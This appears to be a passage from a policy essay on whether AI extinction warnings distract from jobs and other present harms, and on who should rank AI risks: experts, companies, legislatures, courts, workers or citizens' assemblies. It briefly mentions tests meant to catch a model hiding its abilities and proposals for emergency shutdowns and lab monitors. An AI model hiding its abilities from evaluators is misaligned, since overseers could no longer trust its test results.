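American legislatures have not been preoccupied with extinction. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, states had already adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025 when California enacted SB 53, its law on catastrophic AI risk. In the same session, California's legislature also passed a chatbot law that dealt with suicidal teenagers. In May 2025, Congress's Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

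Lawmakers have done much less about jobs, which is what Mollick most wants them to discuss. But it's hard to blame talk of extinction for that. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software when they discipline or dismiss people. Business groups had opposed the bill, and Newsom objected that its requirements were too broad. He could have made that objection even if nobody had ever mentioned superintelligence.

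The best example for the other side comes from Britain, where in February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The government explicitly put severe dangers ahead of an ordinary harm. But the institute's new work included criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and images of child abuse, and other regulators remained responsible for discrimination.

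Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as normal technology, used to argue that talk of extinction distracts from ordinary harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument was wrong about lawmaking as well as individual opinion. His example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which benefited both safety and ethics campaigners, although the two groups were mostly unwilling to work together.

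### Has doom made the companies richer?

Marcus, by contrast, argues that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies "wealthier and more powerful", because investors put in billions more each time somebody warns that AI will kill everyone. He adds that none of the safety research the "Doomers" paid for has produced a working solution to the central problem. On his account, warnings about extinction make ordinary harms worse by strengthening the companies that cause them.

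Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cost lives and thinks self-regulation is inadequate. Marcus also defended Coxon against false attacks and thought the thread useful for revealing what people inside the companies believe. But he rejects the inference that because AI is dangerous, it will kill every human being.

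The claim about investors is hard to support. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but investors had just seen in ChatGPT a product that people wanted. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear of extinction.

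The companies' early history gives Marcus a stronger case. Some founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared that someone else would build advanced AI carelessly. Moskovitz's foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, Moskovitz took part in it, and Bankman-Fried's company invested about $500 million in 2022. So the three donors whom Freethink blames for spreading fear of AI also helped fund a company building it. Fear of extinction did help create these companies, but that doesn't mean each new warning brings them more money now.

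Fear may also reduce public support for AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and 86% wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Those answers would disappoint a company that hoped talk of doom would help it avoid regulation, though costly standards might still keep out its smaller rivals.

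### Which warnings make people act?

Some people who fear extinction have concluded that they should talk about something else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

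Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children came second and were the most consistent, scoring well however the researchers worded them. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

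The paper openly aims to get the public to demand rules that would reduce AI's risks, including extinction. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they recommend talking about jobs and children as a way to get those rules. They have little reason to want extinction messages to do badly, which makes the result more believable. But they also chose the messages, and three badly written sentences could give a theme a low score. One strange message about an AI therapist lowered the overall score for mental health. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so extinction could come last even if it moved many people.

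The result fits a June 2026 poll in which many voters who thought extinction likely did not treat AI as a leading issue (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The response to Coxon's thread in September 2026 makes one part of the paper look wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that much of the public may be unable to engage with extinction at all, because people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The thread spread far beyond the field, and within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell".

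The central finding may still hold, because reading a thread is much easier than contacting a representative. Stated concern also hasn't risen as much as the headlines suggest. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in polls before the episode, about 60% of people were already worried about losing control of AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a similar figure from after the episode, though the question was worded differently. Repeating the message test now would show whether extinction still ranks last when people have heard the warning from someone who built the models.

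### Worries that travel together, and the opposite complaint

Hearing that AI is dangerous in one way may make people trust it less in general. This would explain why extinction headlines slightly raised concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first study, and why Hou and colleagues' readers thought worse of AI's effect on society. People may also worry about both extinction and present harms for the same reason, such as distrust of AI companies. Politics now seems to play a part. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

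Some people who fear extinction complain that ordinary harms draw attention away from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has complained that smaller present-day problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Others say that campaigns against biased AI made "safety" sound like censorship to Republicans, who then stopped listening to warnings about extinction. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, but the administration's hostility to regulation may explain the change just as well.

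There is also a reasonable argument that talk of ordinary harms can draw attention away from extinction. A government could respond to public anger about AI by helping displaced workers, announce that it had dealt with the problem, and leave the most dangerous research unrestricted. But it could also ban superintelligence and make the same announcement while today's models stayed on sale.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis in only one direction, so their result doesn't refute Yudkowsky. The news counts support his side slightly more than Mollick's, since ordinary harms received several times as much coverage as existential ones. But the counts can't show that an article about layoffs replaced one about extinction, because the editor might otherwise have run a story unrelated to AI.

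## Who should decide which harms come first?

Mollick and Yudkowsky each think people are worrying about the wrong danger, and neither has the authority to overrule the other. Somebody still has to decide how much money and legislative time each danger gets. People who know a lot about AI should probably have the most say if the dispute is about facts, but if it is about values, a computer scientist has no better claim to decide than a nurse does.

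### What do the two sides disagree about?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) collects arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, mostly with scientists and technologists. Language models broke each argument into premises of five kinds: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, values and definitions. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final choice. The models also supplied premises that speakers had not stated, including over 40% of their value judgements.

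The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic, kept the pairs that one person couldn't consistently believe, and looked for the points where the arguments conflicted. Some of these conflicts would disappear if the speakers resolved a different one. The rest are root disagreements. The table shows what most of them were about, and the few others were about definitions.

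| Root disagreements about | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 33% |
| Conflicting pairs | 7,526 | 869 | 265 |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on extinction, and 86% of those on jobs, are about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

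Values matter more in arguments about relationships with AI. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, says chatbots can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he doubts that comfort from a machine is worth as much as comfort from a person. The sample on this topic is small, though, so the greater role of values could be due to chance.

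The 7,526 pairs on extinction are combinations of only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. The conclusions also come from one podcast, whose host chose the guests and rarely invited people whose jobs AI threatens. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they didn't check how the models later classified the disagreements.

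A bigger limitation is that the study didn't test how people rank one risk against another. LeCun and Yampolskiy can agree that extinction is unacceptable and still disagree about how much a government should spend to prevent it while people are losing their jobs. The 2023 adversarial collaboration also traced its participants' disagreements mainly to forecasts and causes, but it too mostly examined how likely the risks were rather than which should come first.

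An example from Koçak and colleagues suggests that values matter more once people discuss policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect automation to eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are about causes: whether the gains will spread widely, and whether displaced workers will find other work without help. The other two are about values: whether the change is desirable despite its downsides, and whether something that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action to help those it hurts. More research could narrow the disagreements about causes, but it couldn't settle what society owes the people automation hurts.

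### Measuring a risk already involves values

In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked ordinary Americans and risk specialists to rank 30 activities and technologies by how dangerous they were. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, put nuclear power first, while the specialists put it twentieth. The specialists' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths per year. The League's members knew nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they also cared whether a danger was involuntary, hard to control and able to kill many people at once.

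Slovic later argued that choosing a measure of risk is a political act. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by accidental deaths per miner. Both figures were correct, but a mine owner and a miner might reasonably prefer different ones.

The same problem affects comparisons of AI risks. In the earlier break-even calculation, comparing people's losses one at a time instead of adding them up raised the threshold from 0.15% to 3.75%. Technical knowledge about AI can't show which method is right. Letting the public choose the measure wouldn't necessarily favour ordinary harms. The League's standards would give extra weight to extinction because it is involuntary, uncontrollable and kills everyone at once.

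### Experts

AI researchers have a claim to authority over technical questions, such as whether a test can detect a model that hides its abilities. Airlines similarly rely on experts to decide how often to inspect an engine, and don't ask passengers to vote on it. Officials who don't understand the technical questions about AI may write rules that a dangerous model can easily meet.

But expert estimates are only as good as the arguments behind them. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. The full probability is

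P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the expert's argument is wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The true risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. This is a reason to distrust anyone who says the chance of extinction from AI is practically zero. The possibility of error changes high estimates less. If there is an even chance that the argument behind Hubinger's 10% is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is, the result is 5.5%, which is still alarming.

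Even with a perfect estimate of a risk, people would still have to decide how much of it to accept. In 2000, physicists were assessing whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the acceptable level of risk depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the people running the experiments chose to consult. Those standards might differ from the public's or risk specialists'.

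AI experts differ from the public in other ways too. Pew Research Center surveyed both groups in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* and found that 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. The experts' views also differed by employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. People who distrust companies may prefer to work at universities, so the gap doesn't prove that employers influence experts' views. But a panel's conclusions could still depend on where its members work.

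Some critics think the experts also define the subject too narrowly. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argue in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that technical research alone can't make AI safe. They want researchers to study an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, which they call a sociotechnical approach. For example, a chatbot might pass every laboratory test and still be dangerous if a school used it in place of a counsellor. Lazar also helped organise a workshop on AI safety. In its report on the workshop, Stanford Ethics in Society notes that much work in the field leaves out community groups, though it isn't clear exactly what role they should have.

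Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, objects to broad definitions of "AI safety". In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, he says people deliberately confuse preventing extinction with making AI-generated pictures more diverse, and that this benefits activists who are good at navigating bureaucracies. The charge of bad faith is unsupported, but the practical worry is reasonable, because if one "safety" budget pays for both, officials can shift money between them without anyone noticing. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) sensibly recommends judging each effort to prevent harm on its merits, whatever its label, though someone still has to do the judging.

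Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised their own field, the study of existential risk, in a 2021 paper, "Democratising Risk". They argued that it relied too heavily on the values of a small, unusual group, including the belief that creating vast future populations is enormously important. They thought it undemocratic for such a group to set priorities for everyone, and also expected a wider range of people to make better judgements.

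A small and unusual group can still be right, as epidemiologists were when they warned about pandemics before 2020. Cremer and Kemp's argument therefore does little to show that extinction is unlikely, but it is a much stronger argument against letting that group decide how much others should sacrifice to prevent it.

### Companies

AI companies know things about their models that nobody else does, and they can act faster than a legislature. For example, OpenAI paused part of Astra's training for two weeks when it saw signs of dangerous hacking skills.

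Governments don't let drug companies approve their own medicines, because a company gains from sales while patients bear much of the risk. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* saw the same problem in AI. They gave developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing the risks, but thought users and the general public were most exposed to them.

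Employees who might correct a company's judgement can also lose their jobs. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October 2026, one of whom believed the reason was putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. That is one side's account, and the firings may have had another cause. Outsiders usually can't tell, which is a good reason not to let the company decide which harms come first.

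*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Even more, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62% in 2024. So distrust of companies doesn't imply support for letting politicians decide which harms come first.

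### What the public and the experts worry about

The table shows how many people in the 2024 surveys were "extremely" or "very" concerned about some of the problems Pew Research Center listed.

| Concern | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Less human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |

The two groups differed most over jobs. The experts may have been calmer because they understood the limits of AI better, or because they expected their own careers to go well. AI experts also aren't necessarily experts on labour markets. The public has since become more pessimistic. Pew Research Center found that by June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

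Other experts take unemployment more seriously. When the panel behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated the severity of 24 risks, its top five included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentrated power, but not unemployment. When the panel assumed that governments and companies would take practical precautions, it still gave only five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, including "inequality and unemployment". But the panel counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and layoffs could cost that much without killing anyone. A government that promised to follow the experts would first have to choose which experts to follow and which definition of harm to use.

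Pew's list didn't include extinction, so the table can't show whether people put it above or below job loss. The polls in which most Americans express fear of extinction don't show this either, because people can fear a danger without ranking it above other harms.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Legislatures have the clearest right to decide which harms come first, because voters can remove their members. They also set taxes and spending, so unlike courts or technical agencies, they can weigh AI safety against unemployment benefits. California made a political choice when it set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 casualties, because the facts alone couldn't have given an engineer that number.

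Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, rising electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Extinction was a smaller campaign issue, though one advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano warning about it.

AI was still a minor issue for most voters. In a poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote, while 22% named the economy. In another poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem, more than chose education. Campaigns seem to have thought it mattered more, since technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. The Information's *Six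 Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. The polls don't rule this out, since AI may have added to voters' anger about prices and corruption.

Voters expressed their views most clearly when they could vote on a specific question. They approved more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres, Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Hashim also expects the new Congress to pass a law with tough safety standards, including testing and government approval for the most powerful models. This may be partly wishful, because Hashim favours strong regulation, and President Trump would probably have to sign the law. But if the forecast is right, an election in which candidates talked mainly about jobs, household bills and children will have led to a law aimed largely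 at catastrophes.

Such a law might be wise, but the election wouldn't show that voters wanted it first. According to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), Democrats agree on little about AI, and voters in 2028 will judge them by whether their policies have made a difference to daily life. That gives the party a reason to start with electricity bills.

Money can also distort the choice. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from investors and an OpenAI executive (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It lost the only competitive general-election race it entered. But groups that want stricter rules had also become major spenders, so the winners weren't free of donors' influence either.

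### Do voters neglect unfamiliar dangers?

There is good evidence that voters undervalue prevention. In a 2009 paper on American elections and natural disasters, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians therefore have little to gain from preventing a disaster that voters haven't experienced. The problem is worse for extinction, because no relief effort or election would follow it.

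Politicians sometimes take up a danger that isn't many voters' top concern, perhaps because a small number of people care about it intensely. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two examples, both still only proposals. In November 2026 California officials proposed emergency shutdowns for AI systems and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that treats recursive self-improvement as a source of catastrophic risk. It is much less certain that lawmakers will accept large sacrifices to prevent such a danger.

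Voters' neglect of prevention is a good reason to give experts a formal role in warning the public, but a weaker reason to let them decide, because experts can neglect dangers too. Most of the AI experts in the 2024 survey weren't very worried about job loss, for instance, and they may turn out to be wrong.

### Courts and workers

Courts can help people whom the majority ignores. A family can sue a chatbot company without winning over a majority of voters, and a judge can order the company to hand over documents that a regulator has never seen. Hashim and Irwin report that in October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors.

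Courts mostly deal with harms that have already happened and that break an existing law. An employer who replaces twelve claims assessors with accurate software has usually done nothing illegal. Courts may also turn away people who fear extinction. In 2010 an American appeals court rejected a lawsuit from people who thought the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth, partly because a speculative fear of future harm didn't count as an injury. Courts therefore give priority to harms with identifiable victims, even when others are more serious.

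Workers have a strong claim to be heard about job loss, because they are the ones it harms and they know which parts of their work a machine would do badly. Mollick told Mills that he was "shocked at how little worker-manager perspectives come up" in reporting on AI. Some countries give employees a formal role. Since 2021, German law has let elected works councils bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when a company introduces AI.

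But workers' representatives have interests of their own. The clearest losses so far are among people in their early twenties whom employers never hired, and they have no seat on a works council. A union might protect its members by agreeing to a hiring freeze. A works council in Munich also doesn't represent a call-centre worker in Manila, and it has no special knowledge of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. These limits are a reason to give workers a say in how their employers use AI rather than the final decision on every AI risk.

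### People who have no vote

An American law on AI can affect a Filipino clerk's job or a Kenyan's chance of survival, but neither can vote for Congress. Their priorities may also differ from Americans'. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality in a survey of 37 countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income ones to expect AI to reduce jobs. The European Union has some influence over American companies because they want to sell to its 450 million people, but most countries have much less to bargain with.

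Future people can't vote. Wales has appointed a commissioner to speak for them, but the commissioner can only review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations, not overrule anyone. Giving such an official the power to overrule decisions would be difficult, since nobody knows what future people will want. If the commissioner counted all of Bostrom's 10^16 possible lives equally, future people would outvote everyone alive by more than a million to one. Voters do protect future people to some extent when they protect themselves from extinction.

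### Dividing the decision

Different people could decide the parts of the question they are best at. Dutch law requires that by 2050 nobody living behind the country's main flood defences face more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Parliament chose that limit, and engineers work out how strong each dyke has to be to meet it. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical version, in which people vote on what they want and betting markets predict which policies would achieve it.

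Forecasters would be useful in such a system because they have practice in turning arguments into probabilities, and people can check their record on short-range questions. But Dutch engineers can draw on long records of water levels. There are no such records for an existential catastrophe, and the two groups in the adversarial collaboration estimated its probability at 0.12% and 20%. If a legislature decided to tolerate a 1% risk, the sceptics would say that AI already met the standard, and the concerned group would want drastic action. A betting market couldn't settle the disagreement, because nobody could collect a winning bet on extinction.

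The division might work better for narrower questions that people can settle without agreeing on the probability of extinction. Legislators could decide how much help a displaced worker should get, and economists could test which programmes provide it most cheaply. Legislators could also require outside testing of any model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon, and let specialists design the tests.

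### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly might help with the choice of values. Organisers select ordinary people by lottery so that they roughly match the population, and the members hear from experts, discuss the evidence and make recommendations. Members should give better-informed answers than people in a poll, and they don't have to win an election or please donors. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The members recommended ending the ban, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

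Several groups have tried something similar with AI. In 2019 British researchers held two citizens' juries of 18 people each, which spent five days considering whether it was worth making AI systems less accurate so that they could explain their decisions. The jurors generally preferred accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, but thought explanations were at least as important in hiring and criminal justice. They could evidently make a difficult trade-off and answer differently for different uses, which a single poll question about "AI" would not have shown.

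When world leaders met for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a People's Panel of 11 members of the public followed the events around it. The panel wanted an international body that involved citizens in governing AI, and training so that workers wouldn't be left behind. In early 2024, a Belgian panel of 60 people spent three weekends preparing advice for European leaders. They were broadly hopeful about AI but wanted firm rules and better public education on AI.

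Companies have also experimented with public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model to follow the resulting rules. But Anthropic chose the question and was free to ignore the answers.

Organisers can influence a citizens' assembly through the experts they invite, and people who agree to give up several weekends may differ from those who refuse. Governments can also ignore the results. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them.

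The AI panels also had an easier task than a legislature does. The People's Panel could ask for both international governance and help for workers because nobody made it choose between them. An assembly could be given a fixed budget, hear from people like Hubinger and Narayanan as well as displaced workers, and divide the money between preventing extinction and reducing ordinary harms. The division would still depend partly on which forecasts the members believed, so the organisers would need to ask members how they would divide the money if the risk of extinction were 0.1%, 1% or 10%.
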